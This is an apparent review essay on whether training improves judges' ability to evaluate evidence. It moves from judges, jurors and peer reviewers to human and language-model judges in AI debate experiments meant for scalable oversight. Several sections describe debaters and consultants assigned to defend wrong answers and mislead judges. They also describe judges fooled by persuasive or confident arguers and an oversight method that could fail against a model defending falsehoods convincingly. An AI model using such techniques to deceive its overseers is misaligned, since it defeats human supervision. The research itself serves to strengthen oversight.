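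The judges may have picked up opinions along with a method. Prison sentences rose 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs, but only 4 points, which was not statistically significant, for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect this difference with lecturers such as Milton Friedman, who habitually opened with the case for legalising recreational drugs. Their explanation is a plausible guess, since the two estimates may not really differ.

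The judges showed little sign of becoming better at weighing technical evidence. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the course for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses", but attendees used more economic language in their opinions afterwards and no more statistical language. Later judges did not cite attendees' opinions more often either.

The course's origins were also not neutral. Its founder, Henry Manne, recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing antitrust in his letters, and getting the money from all of them. The lecturers included economists of different political views, and Ash and colleagues think academic respectability made the course more persuasive. Whoever writes a course for judges of AI debates may likewise influence verdicts on subjects the course never mentions, and a developer who measured only whether verdicts changed could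 mistake this influence for successful transfer.

### Deciding which science to admit

American judges also have to decide whether scientific testimony is good enough for a jury to hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether the theory behind the testimony is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong. They should also consider the method's error rate, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, and whether the field generally accepts it. These look like rules for judging evidence on any scientific subject.

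*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state judges about these criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rates. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, which a judge can apply without understanding the science, by relying on other experts' agreement, as Goldman's novice might. The survey is weaker evidence about how well judges would handle a real case, because it tested whether they could explain the concepts, and some who couldn't might still recognise an untestable theory.

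Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, gave judges a more realistic case. A social psychologist wanted to testify in a workplace harassment suit about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards female colleagues. Some judges read about a sound version of the study and others about a version with a planted flaw, so the experimenters knew which versions deserved a better rating.

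Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than other judges did, and rated a study with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) lower. Suspicion alone would have lowered both ratings, so the trained judges seem to have been better at telling the sound study from the confounded one. But scientific training made no difference when the study had no control group, or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results. Overall, the quality of the study did not affect whether judges would admit the testimony.

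The failure over the control group is some evidence against the view that rules about evidence transfer easily. But Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found that graduate training in psychology greatly improved students' ability to notice missing comparisons in everyday problems. The judges may have been trained longer ago or less thoroughly than those students. The experimenters also didn't assign the judges' training, so other differences between the judges could explain even the positive results.

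A more recent national survey, *Judges and forensic science education*, found no association between judges' earlier training and how reliable they thought forensic methods were, but trained judges took a more active view of their role as gatekeepers.

### Jurors and opposing experts

Researchers can test jurors' judgment without knowing which side should win a trial, by keeping the evidence the same and changing something that shouldn't matter. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on chemicals called PCBs. The worker's expert gave the same evidence to everyone, but some jurors heard plain language about diseases of the liver and immune system, while others heard jargon such as "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The researchers also varied whether the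 expert's credentials were outstanding or more modest.

The credentials made him more persuasive only when he used jargon. Jurors who heard the plain version relied mainly on what he said. Each group had only 12 to 16 people, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that people look for surface cues once they can't follow an argument. If so, the same person could judge one case carefully and the next poorly. In an AI debate, a judge who can't follow the argument might go by which side sounds more confident.

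The Supreme Court expected the trial to help with this, because the other side can cross-examine an expert and call its own. That is also the hope behind debate. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews three decades of research on the question, much of it her own, and reports that lawyers are not much better than judges at finding flaws. In one experiment, 95% of the lawyers said they would try to exclude the testimony, and they questioned the methods of a sound study as often as those of a flawed one.

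Opposing experts often did not help jurors tell sound research from flawed research. In experiments by Kovera and Lora Levett, an opposing expert led jurors to doubt both experts, whether the first expert's research was sound or flawed. In one experiment, people read a trial transcript in which the quality of the defence expert's research varied. Adding a prosecution expert produced more guilty verdicts regardless of that quality, even when the prosecution expert specifically criticised the defence expert's methods.

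*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) found the same general scepticism in studies using different materials, including a harassment trial and a murder trial. Levett tried several ways to improve the safeguard, but the results were inconclusive. This scepticism is a response bias that would cancel out in a debate between two fixed answers, but in a trial it hurts whichever side depends more on its expert.

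Another experiment seems to contradict these results. In it, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about a hair comparison in a sexual assault trial. They returned more not-guilty verdicts when an opposing expert testified for the defence, while instructions from the trial judge had no effect. But every juror heard invalid testimony, so jurors who had become more sceptical of all experts would have produced the same result.

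The successes are clearer when somebody explains a flaw well. Kovera reports that informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not unreliable psychological tests. An opposing expert also helped when the expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws one at a time and explain why each undermined the conclusion. These interventions changed what the arguers did, without training the jurors.

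*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) studied the task closest to a debate judge's. Mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak research, and a verdict counted as accurate if the strong research supported it. All the jurors heard cross-examination about matters such as credentials, but half also heard about the flaws in the weaker expert's research. Those jurors reached more accurate verdicts as individuals. So did jurors whose answers to a questionnaire weeks earlier showed that they generally enjoy thinking hard.

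However, only the weaker expert's research was criticized, so a juror could do well by siding with the other expert, without judging whether the criticism was valid. This would not work with debaters trained to win, who would attack the strong study too.

When the jurors deliberated, those who favoured the strong expert were more likely to persuade their group if they talked more about matters such as the experts' credentials. A developer who pools the verdicts of several human judges could therefore get more right answers for worse reasons, and those reasons would not help the judges if the weak side had the better credentials.

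Hans, a legal scholar, has proposed reforms that include letting jurors take notes and ask questions, and giving them tutorials to help them understand scientific evidence. A tutorial on research methods could help in many cases, but one on PCBs would help in very few. An experiment would need to compare the two kinds of tutorial before anyone could attribute any improvement to a general skill.

### Training peer reviewers

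Scientists who review papers know far more about research methods than jurors do, but their judgement also depends on the subject. *Scientists' Evaluations of Research* describes an experiment in which medical faculty and psychologists read short descriptions of flawed studies. Some read about a study of an important topic, such as heart disease, and others read about the same study with a less important topic, such as heartburn. The participants overlooked the flaws more often when the topic was important.

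The best-known trial of reviewer training took place at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Schroter and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned 609 reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to assess a randomised trial. Each reviewer received three papers, one before training and two after. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper.

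Training produced a small, short-lived gain. On the first paper after training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, while the untrained group found 2.13. Even the best group missed about two thirds of the major errors. Six months later, there was no clear difference between the groups.

Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, at 92% and 84%, against 76% without training. Every paper contained serious errors, so rejection was always reasonable, and the trial could not show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more sound papers. Finding a specific planted error is much better evidence that a reviewer can tell sound papers from flawed ones than recommending rejection, because a reviewer can't locate an error through general suspicion alone. All the papers reported randomised trials, the kind of research the training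 had covered, so the study tested whether the lesson applied to new papers but not whether it helped with other methods.

Later trials have been no more encouraging. In 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, reviewed ten randomised trials of training for journal and grant reviewers and concluded that the training may make little or no difference to the quality of reviews. Most of the programmes were short, so this is weak evidence against longer courses.

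### Raters who share a standard

Organisations that need consistent ratings have had more success with frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters to use a scale in the same way. Suppose a company wants supervisors to rate customer-service calls from 1 to 7 for clarity. The trainer defines clarity, plays calls that illustrate different scores, has the supervisors rate practice calls, and then explains how their scores differ from the correct ones. A supervisor might learn that a polite call still scores 2 for clarity if the customer gets the wrong instructions.

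*Rater Training Revisited* (Roch and colleagues, 2012) combined experiments on this kind of training and found that it improved accuracy by about 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 in an earlier meta-analysis. Even the lower estimate is larger than the average gain from critical-thinking courses or lie-detection training. But accuracy in these experiments usually means agreement with the ratings that experts settled on after studying the performances carefully. That measure makes sense when an organisation is free to define good service for itself, but not when the question is whether a medicine works, because experts can agree about that and be wrong.

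In an older kind of rater training, trainers told people to avoid common errors such as giving everyone high marks or letting one good quality influence every score. Bernardin and Pence (1980), in *Effects of Rater Training*, found that such training reduced the supposed errors but also made the ratings less accurate. The raters had learned what a good set of ratings was supposed to look like, but that pattern doesn't fit employees who really are good at everything.

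### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers who hire people to rate AI models' answers often check how often the raters agree, because they can do this without an answer key. Agreement does limit how inaccurate the raters can be, but only loosely. Suppose two raters answer the same yes-or-no questions and agree on a share A of them. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy must therefore satisfy

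(1 − A)/2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ (1 + A)/2

When two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. If they agree on 60% of the questions, their average accuracy is therefore between 20% and 80%. If training raises their agreement to 90%, their average accuracy could be between 5% and 95%, so higher agreement doesn't prove that they have become more accurate.

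In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel reported that trial judges would have reached the same verdict as the jury in about 78% of criminal cases. If each case had one correct verdict, either the judge or the jury was wrong in the other 22%, so their average accuracy was at most 89%. It may have been much lower, since both heard the same evidence and could have made the same mistakes.

Training is especially likely to raise agreement more than accuracy, because it gives everyone the same habits. In *Grant Peer Review* (2015), Sattler and colleagues showed some of 75 public health professors a short video on the US National Institutes of Health scoring scale. Those who watched it agreed more closely on their scores and more often chose the number that the scale assigns to a given description. The study did not test whether they became better at predicting which research would succeed.

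Debate judges trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes, so a developer could wrongly take their agreement on questions without known answers as a sign that they are right. The training might, for instance, have taught them all to trust the debater who cites more sources. Independent mistakes would show up as disagreement. Keeping some judges untrained, or training them on different material, would make agreement more informative, but it couldn't replace testing judges on questions with known answers.

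### Tests on subjects the training left out

Very few of these programmes come with a test on a subject they didn't teach.

| Training | Standard for a correct verdict | Test on a subject not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Economics course, antitrust appeals | None; appeals stand in for errors | No |
| Economics course, all federal courts | None | Yes, criminal sentencing |
| Judges' earlier scientific education | Planted flaws in a study | Possibly, since their education varied |
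| *BMJ* reviewer training | Planted errors in papers | No |
| Frame-of-reference training | Experts' ratings | Rarely; usually new performances on the same scale |

The clearest test on a subject people had not been taught had no standard for judging whether their answers were correct, and the programmes that had a good standard tested people on material close to what they had taught. The judges who read the harassment study come closest to an exception. Their scientific education had probably not covered workplace harassment, but they still did better with one of the three flaws. This modestly supports the idea that rules for evaluating evidence transfer between subjects, as do the results on small samples and missing comparisons.

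The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to learn about confounds from medical studies, learn about workplace psychology, or get no training. Everyone would then hear two experts in a harassment case, one relying on a sound study and the other on a flawed one, each attacking the other's methods. If judging skill transfers, the people who studied medical examples should side with the sound study more often than untrained people do. If Willingham's objection is right, those who studied workplace psychology should improve more.

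## Human judges in experiments on AI debate

Since 2022, researchers have run experiments much like those Irving and Askell asked for, in which people judge debates on questions with known answers that the judges can't settle alone. Researchers in the five main projects never trained judges on one subject and tested them on another, but some judges got months of practice, and the results give some idea of what they learned from it.

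### Short debates about a story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds each to answer two-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset. In one version, workers could see only the story. In another, they also saw short passages that a writer had picked to support each answer, and a third version added the writer's argument for each answer. Writers earned a bonus whenever a worker chose the answer they had defended, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

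The passages helped workers choose the right answer, but adding the arguments did not help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Workers got 68% of these right with the story alone, 73% with the passages, and 72% with the passages and arguments. They were also slightly more likely to choose the longer argument, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average.

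Workers learned after every question whether they had been right. Among those who answered at least 50 questions in a version, accuracy rose by about four percentage points with practice, and the rise was similar with and without arguments. Practice therefore seems to have made people better at searching a story quickly, or more used to the format, but no better at using arguments. The comparison is imperfect because even the workers without arguments could skim the story, so they weren't blind judges. Still, none of the other four projects compared the effect of practice with and without arguments.

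To make the exchange more like a debate, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, followed the single argument for each side with a round of counter-arguments. They gave judges up to five minutes per judgment and used only the better-performing half of the 32 judges from a pilot. These judges answered 75% of questions correctly without arguments and 72% after reading both rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

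The researchers then changed the payments so that judges could expect to gain from answering only if they were at least 75% sure, up from 60%. Judges abstained about three times as often, but the answers they still gave were not significantly more accurate. The change made them more cautious, with no clear effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Experienced debaters and a hidden story

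Michael and colleagues got a better result with the same collection of stories. Their judges never saw the story, but could question the debaters and continue the debate for as long as they liked. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies. Dishonest consultants, who had no opponent to expose them, fooled the judge 40% of the time.

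Michael and colleagues suspect that the questioning, the open-ended length and the hidden story explain why debate helped here but not in the earlier experiments. Their judges were also far more experienced at arguing than crowd workers, and the design does not separate the effect of that experience from the effects of the other changes.

Judges were better calibrated in debate too. The average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points in debate and 17 in consultancy. But when judges of debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. A developer who discarded every verdict below 95% confidence would have gained just four points of accuracy.

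When the same people judged arguments made by GPT-4, debate's advantage disappeared, with 78% accuracy in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, and judges were more accurate in those cases (87%) than when it defended right ones (74%).

### What months of practice taught the judges

These experiments ran from February to August 2023. Judges saw the correct answer after every debate, competed on a leaderboard, and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. This amounted to substantial training, but Michael and colleagues report no comparison of early and late verdicts. The order of the experiments doesn't show whether judges learned either, because consultancies began only in June, when many of the judges had already judged many debates. The measured lead of debate over consultancy is too small if that experience made them better judges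 generally, and too large if they needed practice at consultancy in particular.

The notes from the group meetings are more informative. Some of the advice should work with any arguer who is hiding a text. For example, judges learned to ask a consultant to show more of the story around a quotation, or to describe a plot that would make the other answer right and see whether the consultant could disprove it. Other advice worked because of how GPT-4 behaved. Asking it to summarise the whole story often helped, because a model defending the wrong answer might reveal the right one. Judges also learned to distrust its arguments when they had few quotations, since GPT-4 was bad at using quotations misleadingly.

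A judge who had learned tricks for judging GPT-4's arguments could do better on new stories, and perhaps on new subjects, but only when GPT-4 was arguing.

The judges may also have learned the habits of the people who wrote the questions. Their task was to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and Michael and colleagues say that judging well requires knowing how the questions were made. Each person judged only one question per story, so nobody could build up knowledge of a plot. But over months of practice, a judge could learn what QuALITY's question writers consider a tempting wrong answer, and that knowledge would not help in judging debates about chemistry.

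Some judges were better than others. The top two judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them, although with so few debates each, luck must account for part of that. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for luck. Its estimates imply that a typical judge is right about 86% of the time, a judge one standard deviation better about 90%, and a judge one standard deviation worse about 79%. Choosing good judges could therefore raise accuracy by a few percentage points even if no judge improved.

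How much more training could have done is uncertain. Judges had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong verdicts in debates, and had stopped after a single round in 25%. Michael and colleagues thought judge training or stronger debaters could prevent the most common errors. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman was less hopeful about further gains on these stories, noting that reaching 84% accuracy had taken "a fairly intensive many-month effort" and that there might be few easy improvements left. A rule against stopping after one round would have been an easy improvement that required no training.

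### AI debaters and paid annotators

Better language models changed the result for AI arguers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. They did equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished debate of three rounds, so questioning is a less likely reason for the earlier difference between Michael's results and Parrish's.

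The judges were paid annotators. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with the others and explained their verdicts well. They didn't select judges for accuracy, because a developer supervising an advanced system wouldn't have correct answers to check against. The chosen judges were accurate, although agreement is a weak guide to accuracy.

After the initial training, Khan and colleagues gave judges no more feedback, "to reduce learning effects". The judges then took part in seven smaller experiments before the main test. From the first experiment on, their accuracy was between 86% and 92% whenever they judged finished debates. It showed no sign of steady improvement, but the questions changed every time and the debaters often did, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

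Khan and colleagues found that people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. They measured this on a different set of questions in January 2024, after about two months of experiments. Seeing the arguments therefore raised trained judges' accuracy by roughly 28 percentage points. The experiments didn't measure the judges' accuracy with and without arguments before training, so they can't show how much the training contributed.

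The judges' errors suggest that a course in reasoning would have helped them little. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates. In two thirds of those cases the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in a quarter the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. Khan and colleagues found an invalid step in the judge's logic in only 2% of these errors, so preventing such steps would have raised accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Of 16 judges surveyed, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Judging these debates seems to have depended more on comparing evidence than on following a difficult argument, so the judges' success is weak evidence about debates in which the judge can see everything the debaters can but reasons less well than they do.

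Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were more accurate when the debaters were GPT-4-Turbo than when they were weaker models. Model judges showed the same pattern across a larger range of debaters, and the advantage of defending the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate. With the strongest debaters, a GPT-4-Turbo judge that couldn't see the story was right 76% of the time, much less often than the human judges.

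People were also slightly underconfident in these debates. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides, citing sources. On average, each person judged about nine debates and seven consultancies, giving a verdict before and after each one.

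Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy under consultancy barely changed, from 61% to 60%. The improvements Rahman and colleagues report, 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics, are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The sceptics' gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about seven points over the course of a debate. The mainstream group's gap is larger because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63% to 56%, while the sceptics' rose from 59% to 64%.

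The published counts make it possible to work out how often each group ended up accepting the consultant's answer.

| | Mainstream beliefs | Sceptical beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a consultant who was right | 86% | 82% |
| Accepted a consultant who was wrong | 71% | 53% |
| Discrimination in consultancy (d′) | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 56% | 64% |
| Accuracy after debate | 71% | 69% |

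Sceptics trusted the consultant less, particularly when it was wrong. This may be due to chance, since the difference in accuracy between the groups was not significant once Rahman and colleagues adjusted for politics and experience with AI (p = 0.11). But a general wariness of advisers could also explain it. Such wariness can protect someone who hears a single adviser, but it cancels out in a debate because it applies to both sides.

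Debate also improved calibration. The judges' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the judges did after debate and better than they did after consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the judge. It was right 70% of the time after debate, like the human judges, and up to 78.5% of the time when the researchers told it to take on a participant's background and beliefs. The instructions contained no evidence about the claims, so better knowledge of the subject probably doesn't explain the improvement.

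### One debate each

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they had no hidden text. Each person took part in only one session, so the experiment couldn't show any effect of practice.

| How people judged | Before | After the arguments | After discussion |
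|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Alone, debate on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Alone, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = .028) but hard to interpret. Although Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic, this group started below chance, so a debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The final figure is 53 correct answers from 92 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. The debates moved people toward the right answer on balance, but may not have left them much more accurate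 than a coin toss. People in the consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy.

One topic in the related-subtopic test was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The final question would then ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Debaters had to keep to a general position throughout, such as that supersonic airliners had or had not existed, so a person convinced by the first debate could work out the answer to the final question.

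The p-value of 1.0 comes from comparing the final 58.4% with chance. It is so high largely because Carro and colleagues corrected for running many tests. Without the correction, 52 correct answers out of 89 would give a p-value of about 0.14, which is still not good evidence of an effect.

They nevertheless conclude that the benefit transfers, because people did about as well on the related question as others did on the question debated. But the confidence interval runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so the true difference could be large in either direction. The two groups also had different baselines, and the gain on the related question was only half as large (8 points against 16). Even a convincing result would have shown transfer of a belief rather than of judging skill.

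### Votes and juries

Weighted voting, which gives confident judges more influence, produced the highest accuracy in the human experiments, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from verdicts that people had already given alone or before a discussion. Most of the benefit could come from simple averaging. If three people are each right 61% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 66% of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy when people talked to one another, and improved it by a non-significant three percentage points when one person talked to two AI models.

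Khan and colleagues found a larger benefit from pooling. Combining several confidence-weighted verdicts on the same question raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Their judges were much more accurate to begin with. In both experiments, pooling raised accuracy without any individual judge having to improve.

Debate was less reliable for the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48% after it read debates. Other models started with about half their answers wrong because the researchers had instructed them to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed.

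Juries of models tended to conform. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8% of the time. When the jury had to reach consensus, the minority yielded to the majority 54% of the time and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Juries of seven did no better than juries of three.

Mixing models from different companies helped. In mixed juries of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% (p = .006). But the same judges had been right 61% of the time before reading the debate, so about half of that gain only restored accuracy they had lost during it. The mixed juries also used more varied personas, so different training may not be the only reason they did better.

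### From one subject to another

After a debate, people were right 84% to 88% of the time about stories they couldn't read, 70% about COVID-19 and 58% about obscure technology. Different people judged different debaters in each case, so these figures don't show that judging skill fades with distance from fiction. The evidence also differed, because judges in the story experiments could be certain that a marked quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues argue that without that certainty a dishonest debater could invent another plot, and their AI judges did worse when debaters couldn't quote the text. Judges may need evidence they can check for themselves more than they need practice.

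Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing a change of subject when they gave model judges claims about climate change. They hadn't trained those judges on COVID-19 claims first, so the trials could show whether debate works on another subject but not whether judging skill carries over to it.

Bowman planned early on to train human judges with feedback "in a training domain", and he listed transfer between domains as a next step for work with AI debaters. He also asked whether human judging has blind spots that training can't remove. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael acknowledged that his group's human experiments covered only one domain. He expected debate to need many human judges and about as much investment as companies already put into RLHF.

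Michael and colleagues proposed giving skilled judges calibration training and continuous feedback on a wide variety of questions, then using their verdicts to train an AI judge. They warned that suitable questions would be hard to find, because the judges have to be unfamiliar with the subject and they learn something about it from every debate they judge.

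## Language models trained to judge debates

Model judges avoid part of this difficulty. A researcher can reset a model after every debate, so it learns about a subject only when the researcher wants it to. In 2023 and 2024, three groups trained models to judge debates, and two of them also trained a blind judge on the same questions.

### What untrained judges gained

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used four models with no special training to judge debates between copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The debates covered nine sets of two-choice questions. For three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. One set used images that everyone could see. For the other five, which covered college exams, graduate-level science, arithmetic, logic puzzles and common misconceptions, the debaters had no extra material.

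Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A tougher test is to compare debate with the same judge answering alone. The table shows that comparison for the five sets in which nothing was hidden from the judge.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
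| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues thought the middle two rows were the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They concluded that debate helped these judges only slightly or not at all.

When a model argued for the answer it would have given anyway and had no opponent, the judge was about as easily convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. With an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones. On the five sets in which nothing was hidden, the model was right 84% of the time, so the small loss on right answers offset the large gain on wrong ones, and overall accuracy stayed the same or fell.

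Showing the judge six worked examples instead of training it did not significantly improve its verdicts, and asking it to reason step by step either made no difference or made them worse.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges lacked practice. Companies train models mostly to answer questions, and few training examples involve choosing between two opposing speeches. Kenton and colleagues suggested fine-tuning judges on debates, which means training an existing model further on that one task. If they are right, part of any gain would come from getting used to the format. That part should carry over to every subject, but it would probably level off quickly, as improvement does after the first round of feedback in calibration training.

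Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from the two pairings of models in which a critic hadn't helped, and found a more specific weakness. Once a critic joined in, the judge checked the proposed answer far less often, and it summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. Training might correct this, but the critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so more checking might have helped little.

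*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version of this work, added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only judges above a threshold of capability. This fits Irving and Askell's conjecture and suggests that training may do little for the weakest judges.

### Training the judge and the debater together

Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment at Anthropic started from versions of the company's Claude 2 model. The training repeated four steps.

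1. The debater read a story from QuALITY and wrote an argument for each of two answers, without seeing one argument while writing the other. A program marked which quotations really came from the story.
2. The judge, which couldn't see the story, read both arguments and gave each answer a probability.
3. The debater got a reward for the argument the judge preferred and an equal penalty for the other. The amount was the logarithm of the judge's odds. If the judge gave answer A 80%, the argument for A earned ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the argument for B lost the same.
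4. On a random share of the debates, training also moved the judge's verdict towards the correct answer.

The correct answers affected the debater's reward only through the judge, which was supposed to become harder to mislead. Radhakrishnan also trained a blind judge on the same questions and tested both judges on 500 others.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
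| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The arguments therefore raised the judge's accuracy by 4.8 points more after training than before. Each version of the judge judged arguments from the same pool of debaters, so better arguments can't explain the rise. With 500 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of almost four points, although the margin is narrower when judges are compared on the same questions.

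The comparison with the blind judge doesn't rule out that some of the 4.8 points come from remembering plots. QuALITY has several questions about each story, and Radhakrishnan chose the 500 test questions at random. The ordinary judge had therefore probably read quotations from many of the test stories during training, whereas the blind judge had seen only questions and answers.

A second result is harder to explain by memory. Radhakrishnan gave each debater an Elo score, the rating system used in chess, based on how often it beat the others. When one debater was much stronger than its opponent, judges tended to side with it even if it was wrong. The judge with 50 steps of training was noticeably less prone to this, as one would expect if it had learned to look past persuasive writing. However, all the debaters were versions of Claude 2, and the judge had trained on arguments from that family.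 When both debaters became stronger, the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend.

Anthropic's plan at the time was for the judge to become familiar with particular debaters. The judge and a fixed group of debaters would develop their own norms of argument during training, with no rules set in advance. The debaters would learn what convinced the judge, and the judge would learn which norms led to accurate verdicts. These norms might be sound rules of evidence, or they might work only within the group. A judge might learn, for instance, to trust the side that quotes dialogue because a debater in the group happens to find dialogue mainly when arguing for the correct answer.

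### GPT-3.5 as a judge of GPT-4o

George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, trained judges on subjects other than fiction. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which includes mathematics, chemistry, law and history, and hid nothing from the judge. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then debated for three turns, one arguing for that answer and the other for the correct one.

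George and colleagues fine-tuned two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, on 500 of these debates with the correct answers. They also fine-tuned blind judges on the same 500 questions, and tested all the judges on 1,000 other questions. They presented each debate in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second speaker.

| Debaters | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge | GPT-4o judge |
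|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind judge) | 69.2% | 73.0% | 79.8% |
| Copies of the judge's own base model | 69.75% | 77.65% | 82.85% |
| GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% | |
| GPT-4o, best of four attempts at each turn | 75.2% | 79.75% | |

The best debates raised accuracy by 6 points for GPT-3.5 and 6.75 for GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o judge's gain was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning seems to have been necessary, because a GPT-3.5 judge without it never did better than the blind judge, whichever model was debating.

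With the best debates, GPT-4o mini was right almost exactly as often as a fine-tuned GPT-4o answering blind. The debates may therefore have done little more than pass on the knowledge of the debaters' model. That would still be useful to a supervisor, but the judge could have gained that knowledge without weighing any arguments. George and colleagues point out that companies train models such as GPT-4o to be helpful and harmless, which may make them argue less well for answers that contradict their own knowledge. After training on 500 examples, a judge might simply recognise a half-hearted defence. This cue would work in law as well as in chemistry, but it would fail against a model that had learned to defend false answers with conviction.

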